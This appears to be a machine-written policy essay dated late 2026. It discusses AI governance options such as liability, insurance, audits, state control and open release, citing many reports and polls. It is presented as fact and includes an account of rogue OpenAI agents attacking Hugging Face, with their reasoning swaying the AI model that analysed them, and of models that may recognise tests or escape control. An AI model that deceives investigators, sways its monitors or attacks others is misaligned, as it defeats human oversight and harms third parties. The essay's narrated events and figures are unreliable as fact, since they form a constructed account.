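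Anthropic's announcement of November 30 went further. The company postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment by then. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

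Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so it loses much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, examine the waiting period, including the longer version that Amodei wants the law to require.

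| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

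The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait gains only about four months, less than the extra year or two that Amodei has argued could greatly reduce the danger. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other, and they measure only time. If the six weeks make the weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worth more than two or three days suggests.

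Outsiders have had to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or can tell when the work starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which its 14-day rule exempts, and what counts as capabilities research. The independent evaluators it has begun to admit could check these things if it gives them enough access. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares went on sale.

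Some employees of AI companies doubt that this restraint is enough. In late November Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI questioned whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* adds that staff feared their leaders would put profits first. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

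If employees left in large numbers, Amodei's race to the top would work against his own company. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have already broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Amodei does not expect voluntary measures to be enough, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports his view that only a law can make every developer comply.

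## Can liability, insurance and required audits create demand for safety?

The developer in the earlier example would turn down a $20 million safeguard because nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. A legislature can change that calculation without knowing anything about the safeguard, by making the developer pay for the harm it causes or requiring it to carry insurance or hire an auditor.

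### Making the developer pay

American accident law relies mostly on negligence. Victims must show that a company took less care than a reasonable one would, and that this caused their loss. That is hard to prove in AI, where nobody has settled what reasonable care is and the developer holds most of the records. Under strict liability, which American courts already apply to blasting with explosives, the developer would pay even if it had been careful. It would therefore have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of.

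*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the legal research group LawAI, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for what their models do unintentionally. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force, pointed instead to existing product-liability law in an interview that MeriTalk reported. In Europe, a revised directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving negligence. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

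Liability works only if the developer can pay. The safeguard in the example cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%, so full liability would make it worth about $100 million to a company that could pay the whole bill. But a company with assets of $1 billion cannot lose more than that:

1% × $1 billion = $10 million

The safeguard costs twice as much, so the company still turns it down. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it owes. A rich company would also turn the safeguard down if victims rarely won. If courts made it pay for only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard would be worth little more than $10 million to it. Victims of an altered open model might recover even less, because they would first have to find the person who altered it.

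Even Anthropic, with a market value of around $1.3 trillion, might be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster. Most of that value reflects profits that investors expect in the future, and the disaster could wipe out those expected profits. In the very worst cases, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue.

LawAI's report therefore recommends larger punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation, to deal with catastrophes that nobody can insure. Courts could use them to charge developers for near misses. Suppose that a careless practice causes 100 small break-ins, each costing $1 million, for every disaster that costs $10 billion and bankrupts the developer. To make the developer bear the full cost in advance, courts would have to add $100 million in punitive damages for each break-in. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive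 damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a court would probably award no more than about $9 million.

### What insurers cover and exclude

With insurance, a company pays a regular premium instead of bearing the cost of a rare disaster itself. If the chances in the example are yearly, a policy covering the whole $10 billion would cost at least 2% of that, or $200 million, a year. The safeguard would halve the expected claims, so an insurer that could confirm it worked could lower the premium by $100 million. Compulsory insurance would also help with judgment-proof companies, because a developer with $1 billion of assets would have to pay a premium based on the full $10 billion. LawAI's report calls for compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

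Insurers have been moving towards excluding AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Businesses can buy special cover instead. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when a model performs worse than expected. Another start-up, AIUC, ties its insurance to outside checks against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, which covers matters such as security, data protection and reliability.

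These policies mainly protect businesses that use AI, as most safety software does. Developers' own cover is small compared with the harm they could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of the damage from the accident in the example.

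Insurers are cautious partly because they have little history to work from and partly because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects 100 claims a year, totalling $100 million. If the losses are unrelated, it will almost never have to pay more than $150 million. But if every loss comes from a fault in one shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but few insurers could survive a year with $10 billion in claims.

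### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not cover a large accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators buy the $60 million of private insurance then available and added $500 million of government cover.

The industry has since replaced most of the government's share. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 reactors pay up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

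Pooling liability gives every operator a stake in the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and a plant's rating affects its property insurance premium. AI developers could form a similar pool, but it would have very few members. If the six signatories of the White House accord split the bill for a $10 billion accident equally, each would owe about $1.7 billion. If the damage were $300 billion, which is in the range Amodei fears from a botnet, each would owe $50 billion.

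A limit on liability also gives a developer less reason to prevent damage above the limit. Nuclear operators have to satisfy a federal regulator that can shut down a reactor, so their insurance was never the main safeguard. A public backstop for AI without such a regulator would protect victims but also subsidise risky development.

### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

A law that requires audits creates paying customers for auditors whatever insurers decide. AP quotes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants such a requirement for all frontier developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, proposed giving private bodies a larger role in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their scheme works as follows:

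1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a minimum level of access to credit in banking, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits.
3. Every AI developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which.
4. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements and checks that its clients meet them, for example with risk assessments, simulated attacks or monitoring tools.
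5. The government measures the results and takes away the licence of a regulator that performs badly.

Private regulators would compete to cut costs and find less burdensome methods, but all would have to reach the same public goal. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract money and talent that public agencies lack. They accept that the government would still need enough expertise to measure outcomes, and that regulators must believe they could lose their licences.

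Judging private regulators by outcomes works better for car accidents than for AI catastrophes, because cars crash often enough to show which regulator is doing badly. Suppose a private regulator oversees five developers so poorly that each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the regulator would probably keep its licence throughout. The government would have to judge it by smaller incidents instead, which private regulators or the developers they oversee might be tempted to under-report.

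The independent verification organisations in current bills are a more limited version of the private regulators Hadfield and Clark propose. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection against lawsuits, so liability would have created demand for it. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law make audits compulsory instead. Their auditors mainly check whether a developer is following the statute and its own safety framework, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators would also write the technical rules.

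*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a market for audits, combined with standards that government and industry set together and liability after harm occurs. The combination makes sense because an auditor can help a court decide what counts as reasonable care, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to fix what the auditor finds.

### When the client pays the auditor

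Credit rating agencies are the best-known warning about required audits. Investors once paid the agencies to judge the risk of bonds, but from the 1970s the companies selling the bonds paid instead. A seller that disliked a rating could try another agency. American rules also required many banks and funds to hold highly rated securities, so the agencies had customers even if their ratings were unreliable. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to huge numbers of mortgage-backed securities, and a federal inquiry into the financial crisis found that it later downgraded 83% of them.

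A developer that must buy an audit has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. The most direct remedy is to have somebody else choose the auditor. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar system for credit ratings, but the commission never introduced one.

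Accounting offers milder remedies. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a body to inspect auditors, barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. These rules would probably disqualify some current arrangements in AI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Goodfire, will publish what it learns but will also help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

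Kupor has suggested that private auditors could report to a company's board while government officials keep the power to verify compliance and enforce the rules. Officials could catch a lenient auditor by repeating a sample of its checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations and taking no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But it still depends on the companies' permission. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre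 with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up the audit. METR has still been willing to criticise Anthropic.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It also lists ways this could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. The report includes a review by Claude, but this is not a substitute for an outside review.

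METR published its outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers agreed that their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reassurance will therefore weaken as the models improve.

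The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which was enough to judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. It also included examples missing from the public version, which made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. But reviewers working this way cannot discover an incident that the company left out of its report.

METR had far more access for two assessments in November of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. Its staff disagreed among themselves on some points, and the estimate may not apply to messier work.

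| | October review | November assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | AI speeding up AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report, other company data and interviews |
| Redactions | None, though Anthropic could have vetoed publication | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed-up |
| METR's view of the risk | Low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

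METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed a warning threshold it had set for itself, which shows the value of access. But readers could check much less of the reasoning because of redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said these were meant to keep other developers from learning how to speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reason for the redactions is serious, though they also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. A government reviewer with full access could at least check whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions.

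In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, agreeing that the risk was low but finding that the evidence was not enough to show it. A financial auditor who lacks enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. METR's verdicts are better understood as informed judgments than as certificates of safety.

More access would solve only part of the problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science is not yet good enough to support the way people talk about "auditing". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on existing tests. Auditors can more easily check a company's conduct, such as whether it runs its monitors, reports incidents and keeps to a promised waiting period. Such an audit might have revealed,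 before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI had monitors it was not using.

### Are there enough auditors for December 31?

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the White House accord sets no technical standards for the external audit and does not say who may carry it out. All six signatories can therefore meet the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor, and a company could do so by signing a contract with an ordinary accounting or security firm on the last day of the year.

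Finding people who can examine a frontier model is much harder. OpenAI says its agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce fulfil its commitments under the accord. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, although it had also asked to examine internal incidents. By Mowshowitz's account, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the job the accord gives to an auditor and the one current methods suit best.

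The terms also limit the assessors. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions have weakened its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

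Anthropic has given six METR researchers the same access as employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasted them with the government examiners who work inside large banks, whose teams have rotating staff and decades of experience. If each signatory needed four teams the size of Apollo's, the accord would require 144 specialists at once. The two leading developers already share METR.

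Requiring audits by law would help in the long run, because auditors with guaranteed customers can afford to recruit and train staff. They would have to compete for those staff with developers, which can pay far more. Illinois has given developers and auditors until 2028 to prepare, which is more realistic than the four weeks between the December 3 meeting and the accord's deadline.

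## Which option is most likely to prevail?

An option may not prevail even if it works well, because governments and companies adopt what suits them. The table gives rough judgements of how well each option worked in early December 2026. "Local authority" here means towns and counties.

| | State scrutiny | Open release | Local authority | Market for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the people in charge see? | Fair: large sites and chip sales, but not what the chips compute | Fair: anyone can study the weights, but nobody sees who runs them | Poor: little beyond land, water and grid connections | Fair: auditors see what the developer agrees to show them |
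| What can they stop? | Fair: a release, but not an internal test | Poor: nobody can recall a downloaded copy | Fair: a new building, but not a model in an existing one | Poor: customers can leave, but they cannot halt a test |
| How fast can they act? | Fair: export controls work at once, but new laws take years | Fair: defenders can use a new model immediately, and so can attackers | Poor: votes take months and mostly affect future sites | Fair: buyers can switch in weeks, but lawsuits take years |
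| Who answers for the result? | Fair: developers can sue, but the review criteria are secret | Poor: the developer, the person who altered the model and the user can blame one another | Good: residents can vote officials out | Fair: courts can award damages, up to what the company can pay |
| What happens when someone refuses to take part? | Fair: American developers need the government's goodwill, but foreign ones need it less | Poor: developers can keep their weights, and users can strip out safeguards | Poor: the company can build elsewhere | Poor: the company can look for a lenient auditor |

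State scrutiny is the only option with no "poor" rating, though its ratings assume that officials use their powers honestly. Adding up the columns would be misleading because, for example, residents can hold a council to account, but only for decisions that barely affect frontier models.

### The Hugging Face incident under each option

Officials watching OpenAI's data centres from outside in July 2026 would have noticed nothing, because running agents through a test looks like any other inference. A duty to report the early warnings of late May might have helped, but officials would still have had to interpret the reports.

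The later investigation shows how hard that can be. Three people carried it out for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, because they could not have read all the records in the time available. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that, according to METR's chief scientist, the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysing it. A government inspector would therefore need access to the records and either a capable model from another source or far more time.

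Open release would probably not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI never meant to publish the model that led it. Outsiders already knew that agents could misbehave. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But outsiders had no authority to stop OpenAI's test. An open model did help Hugging Face analyse the attack afterwards.

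A county would have seen no sign of trouble, and all 700 attacking agents could have run under a 25-megawatt cap. California sued in response, but any penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face.

Only the market option offers the victim compensation, since Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its costs. By Amodei's account, the attack cost little, so a claim would hardly worry a company as large as OpenAI. An earlier audit might have done more good by revealing that OpenAI had monitors it was not using, but nobody could compel one. Even after the attack, OpenAI set the investigators' terms. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited them to the week of the attack, although the whole episode lasted two months, and let them into its offices for only a few days.

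A compulsory report in late May, followed by an audit of the monitors, would have had the best chance of preventing the attack. That would have required a law and people qualified to do the audit.

### Security fears favour the state

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects the state to take control of advanced AI by default. In *Locked Down*, he points out that modern states have brought tanks, missiles and supercomputers under their control, but failed to do so with encryption in the 1990s because it was too hard to contain. Frontier AI is much easier to control because it needs large data centres, steady investment and the government's goodwill. A government with the best models could also use them to watch for competing projects, which would help it stay in control.

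Leicht expects this to happen through a series of reasonable questions. Officials first ask whether users can remove an open model's safeguards. Then they ask whether a competitor could copy a closed model by studying its answers, whether a customer could get around its refusals and whether a thief could steal its weights. Companies can honestly say only that these things are unlikely or would take time, which does not satisfy worried officials. Each scare brings new restrictions, and officials later withdraw only some of them.

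The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern. The administration lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after 19 days, but the informal review of new models continued. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, fought the executive order behind that review but won only a short delay and a shorter review period. Leicht thinks Sacks lost because the decision was up to officials who were worried about security, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had heard small banks' concerns about hacking.

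However, after the Hugging Face attack, the biggest shock so far, the administration settled for voluntary promises rather than inspections. Trump still opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Leicht's argument is therefore more convincing about the release of models than about what happens inside data centres.

The objection that state control would cripple America's AI industry has become weaker. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has spent four years building the world's most extensive AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing, without dramatically slowing innovation. However, China's developers still trail the American leaders.

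### Can open release survive?

Open release could survive even if every American developer abandoned it. It needs only one developer near the frontier that is willing to publish its models' weights, and that developer can be outside the US government's control. Several Chinese companies now fit this description, with models that trail the best closed ones by a few months.

Computers became less centralised over time, a precedent that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, discusses in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). In the 1960s computers were large machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as tools of the military. Hobbyists in 1970s California wanted small, cheap machines that anyone could own, and their movement led to the personal computer. But frontier AI is moving the other way, towards larger systems in larger data centres.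 Barak worries that power could become concentrated by default, though he thinks people and legislators can still choose otherwise.

Governments are also less likely to give up control of AI than of earlier technologies, because they already know it matters. Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, argues that governments mostly let a technology decentralise when they fail to see its importance in time. The US government, for example, gave up much of its control over the internet's address system to ICANN, a non-profit, and struggled when it later tried to regain influence.

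In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht doubts that Washington would welcome an open model, funded by America's allies, that stays close to the frontier. If the model were four months behind, American defenders would have only that long to prepare for each new danger, and American companies would have only that long to sell a new ability before a free competitor arrived. He estimates that building a true frontier model instead would cost the allies about $500 billion over four years. Several rich countries could afford that together, but he cannot imagine a finance ministry agreeing to it now.

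Over the next year or two, open release will depend largely on Chinese companies and on whether Beijing adopts the export controls it proposed in October.

### Voters want AI to slow down

Most Americans want slower AI development, though pollsters have asked about this in different ways. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". In a YouGov poll for The Economist, 71% thought development was too quick, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*.

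Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most preferred to slow it down. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. If only the United States slowed down, China might develop AI faster, which may be why politicians find it easier to promise safety than to say what they would halt.

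People also disagree about who should oversee AI. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 28% of registered voters preferred the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. That was before the export controls on Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face, so opinion may have shifted. In the later CBS poll, most people thought companies and the government shared the responsibility, and they did not trust companies to manage AI alone.

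The November 2026 elections made this mood politically important. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so voters worried about superintelligence and voters worried about electricity bills may have given the same answer.

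Groups that supported regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections and their opponents $27.9 million, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report. Money did not always decide the result. Alex Bores, an author of New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress despite a large spending advantage. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that the Democratic arm of an industry-funded group had intervened in 15 of the party's primaries, so the new majority may be less united than its size suggests.

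Before the vote, Leicht predicted in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that politicians would avoid the subject until the elections and then decide that they could not face voters again without having acted. In an early sign of this, two Democrats and a Republican now lead a House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. But some future committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' authority.

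The biggest obstacle to a federal law is pre-emption. Blair Levin, a former telecommunications official, predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that Democrats would refuse to override state laws broadly and that Trump would be unlikely to sign a bill that left them standing. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to overturn a veto:

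House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans

Those numbers are high but might be reached. Before the elections, the policy consultant Evan Swarztrauber told Broadband Breakfast that losing the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher AI bills, and that a compromise might override only state rules on safety testing.

States can move sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and they gained full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, where the new attorneys general could bring suits like California's. Some Republicans also support limits on data centres. In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze new grid connections for them after requests reached more than five times the grid's record peak demand.

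### Self-policing and the fear of lawsuits

The market's main political advantage is that it requires little of the government. The White House prefers companies to police themselves, and Leicht thinks many officials would be glad not to be responsible for every strange new risk. He argues that if private evaluators became clearly better than the government at testing models, officials would find it harder to justify moving that testing into a security agency.

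Fear of lawsuits pushes companies the same way, and both the new attorneys general and the bipartisan AI LEAD Act could increase it. The Act would classify AI systems as products, which would make it easier to apply product-liability law to them.

But self-policing has few defenders outside the industry and the administration. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has called for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt models that could cause a catastrophe. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by TechRadar, 74% of Americans thought the government should do more to regulate AI. The market for safety is therefore more likely to grow by supplying legally required audits and insurance than by replacing regulation.

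### How the options help and block one another

Open models limit how long a restriction on closed models can hold back criminals, but the restriction may also slow the development of open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. This would not be true if Chinese developers could keep up the pace on their own.

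Local refusals can push building abroad. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia in this context, though Google may have had other reasons. Leicht thinks developers want to spread their sites across more countries, partly because of opposition at home. A country that can get a one-gigawatt site running within one to two years could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. That site would be larger than the one in Abilene, and American inspectors would have no automatic right to enter it. Washington could still decide whether to let the chips leave the United States.

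Local caps could also make it harder for a central government to inspect data centres at home. If developers spread a training run over many 25-megawatt sites, inspectors would have more buildings to find and visit.

A federal audit requirement would create work for private auditors, but secrecy could keep them from doing it. The benchmark used to decide which models need federal review is already classified. If the government also classified the test results, outside evaluators without security clearances could not check them, and soon only the security agencies could judge their own decisions.

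### Aviation, climate, organic food and open-source software

Aviation shows what strong state scrutiny can look like. A regulator must approve an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, and can ground it later. In the United States, a separate agency investigates crashes and can demand evidence, but does not write the rules. METR wants similar independent investigations of serious AI incidents, with access to the models and their training data. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares a company trying to hide an unapproved training run from inspectors to a pilot trying to take off without air traffic control noticing.

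Frontier AI resembles aviation in having a few large manufacturers and expensive equipment. But unlike an airliner, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, and people can download copies of some models. Aviation also shows the risk of letting companies police themselves. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 before authorities grounded it.

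Climate policy is closer to how governments now treat AI internationally. Each country bears the losses from its own restraint, while the benefits spread around the world. The White House accord and the Paris Call on AI rely on promises, much as the Paris Agreement does. However, emissions come from billions of machines, while Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. A binding agreement on AI should therefore be easier to verify than one on emissions, if the main powers wanted it.

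AI products that mainly affect their buyers are comparable to organic food. Shoppers pay extra for the organic label and are the main victims if it is false. A bank buying an AI agent is in a similar position, but a label does little to protect people who aren't part of the sale.

Anyone may copy and change open-source software without a regulator's approval. The system depends on somebody finding and fixing faults. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted much of the web's traffic and had very few maintainers. Large technology companies then helped to pay for its upkeep. Open-weight models have the same weakness, and their faults are harder to repair because nobody can find them by reading the weights, as a programmer can by reading code.

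At the end of 2026, governance of the most advanced AI models therefore resembles climate policy, except that a model is occasionally grounded as an aircraft might be. Governance of models a few months behind them resembles that of open-source software, and the trade in safety tools is most like the market for organic food. AI could move towards the aviation model if accidents became frequent and visible enough for customers and voters to demand it, but a single catastrophe could do immense harm before anyone had learned from smaller accidents.

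### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project sorts possible futures into four plans. Marsh, a guest writer for the group, described them in 2025 in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*.

| Plan | Who leads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China | They agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance |
| B | The US government | It builds a lead of at least a year, then uses that time for alignment research |
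| C | One or more companies with some concern about alignment | They gather compute to get ahead, hoping to spend the lead on safety later |
| D | Competing companies | They race, the leader is unconcerned about alignment and the government does little |

Marsh considered C or D most likely and A least likely, although he thought A was by far the best. In July 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it, and roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happened. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its detailed version of Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In a comment below the announcement, one reader objected that the scenario left out the obvious possibility that the US government might simply take over the AI companies.

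The US government has become much more involved in AI since Marsh wrote, which makes Plan B more plausible than it was. But it is still far from running frontier AI, and the leading companies still decide what to train. Plan C is closest to the current situation, since Anthropic is both a leader and willing to delay a model for safety. The plans mainly address who will control superintelligence, so none of them gives towns or customers much of a role.

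The group's timelines matter as much as its plans. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. They calculate from it that AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

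Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Both forecasts put the most important decisions uncomfortably close to the start of the new laws, since neither the Illinois audits nor most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect before 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, the powers that matter will be those presidents and companies already have.

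Fast progress would also weaken the case for spreading AI widely and relying on better defences. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, calls this strategy "immunization" and thinks it works only if society has enough time to strengthen its defences as AI improves. He thinks dominance by one country could work if its lead were large or AI were easy to control. International inspections would work only if nations were willing to enforce a treaty and no uncooperative country were far ahead. These conditions are hard to meet, which helps explain why none of these forecasters expects a smooth path.

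Several of these forecasters dislike the outcomes they expect. Leicht fears secret decisions by intelligence agencies or political appointees, Barak wants power to stay widely spread, and Kokotajlo wants the agreement that he considers unlikely. Their forecasts could still be wrong, but they don't seem to be wishful thinking.

### Three combinations to watch for

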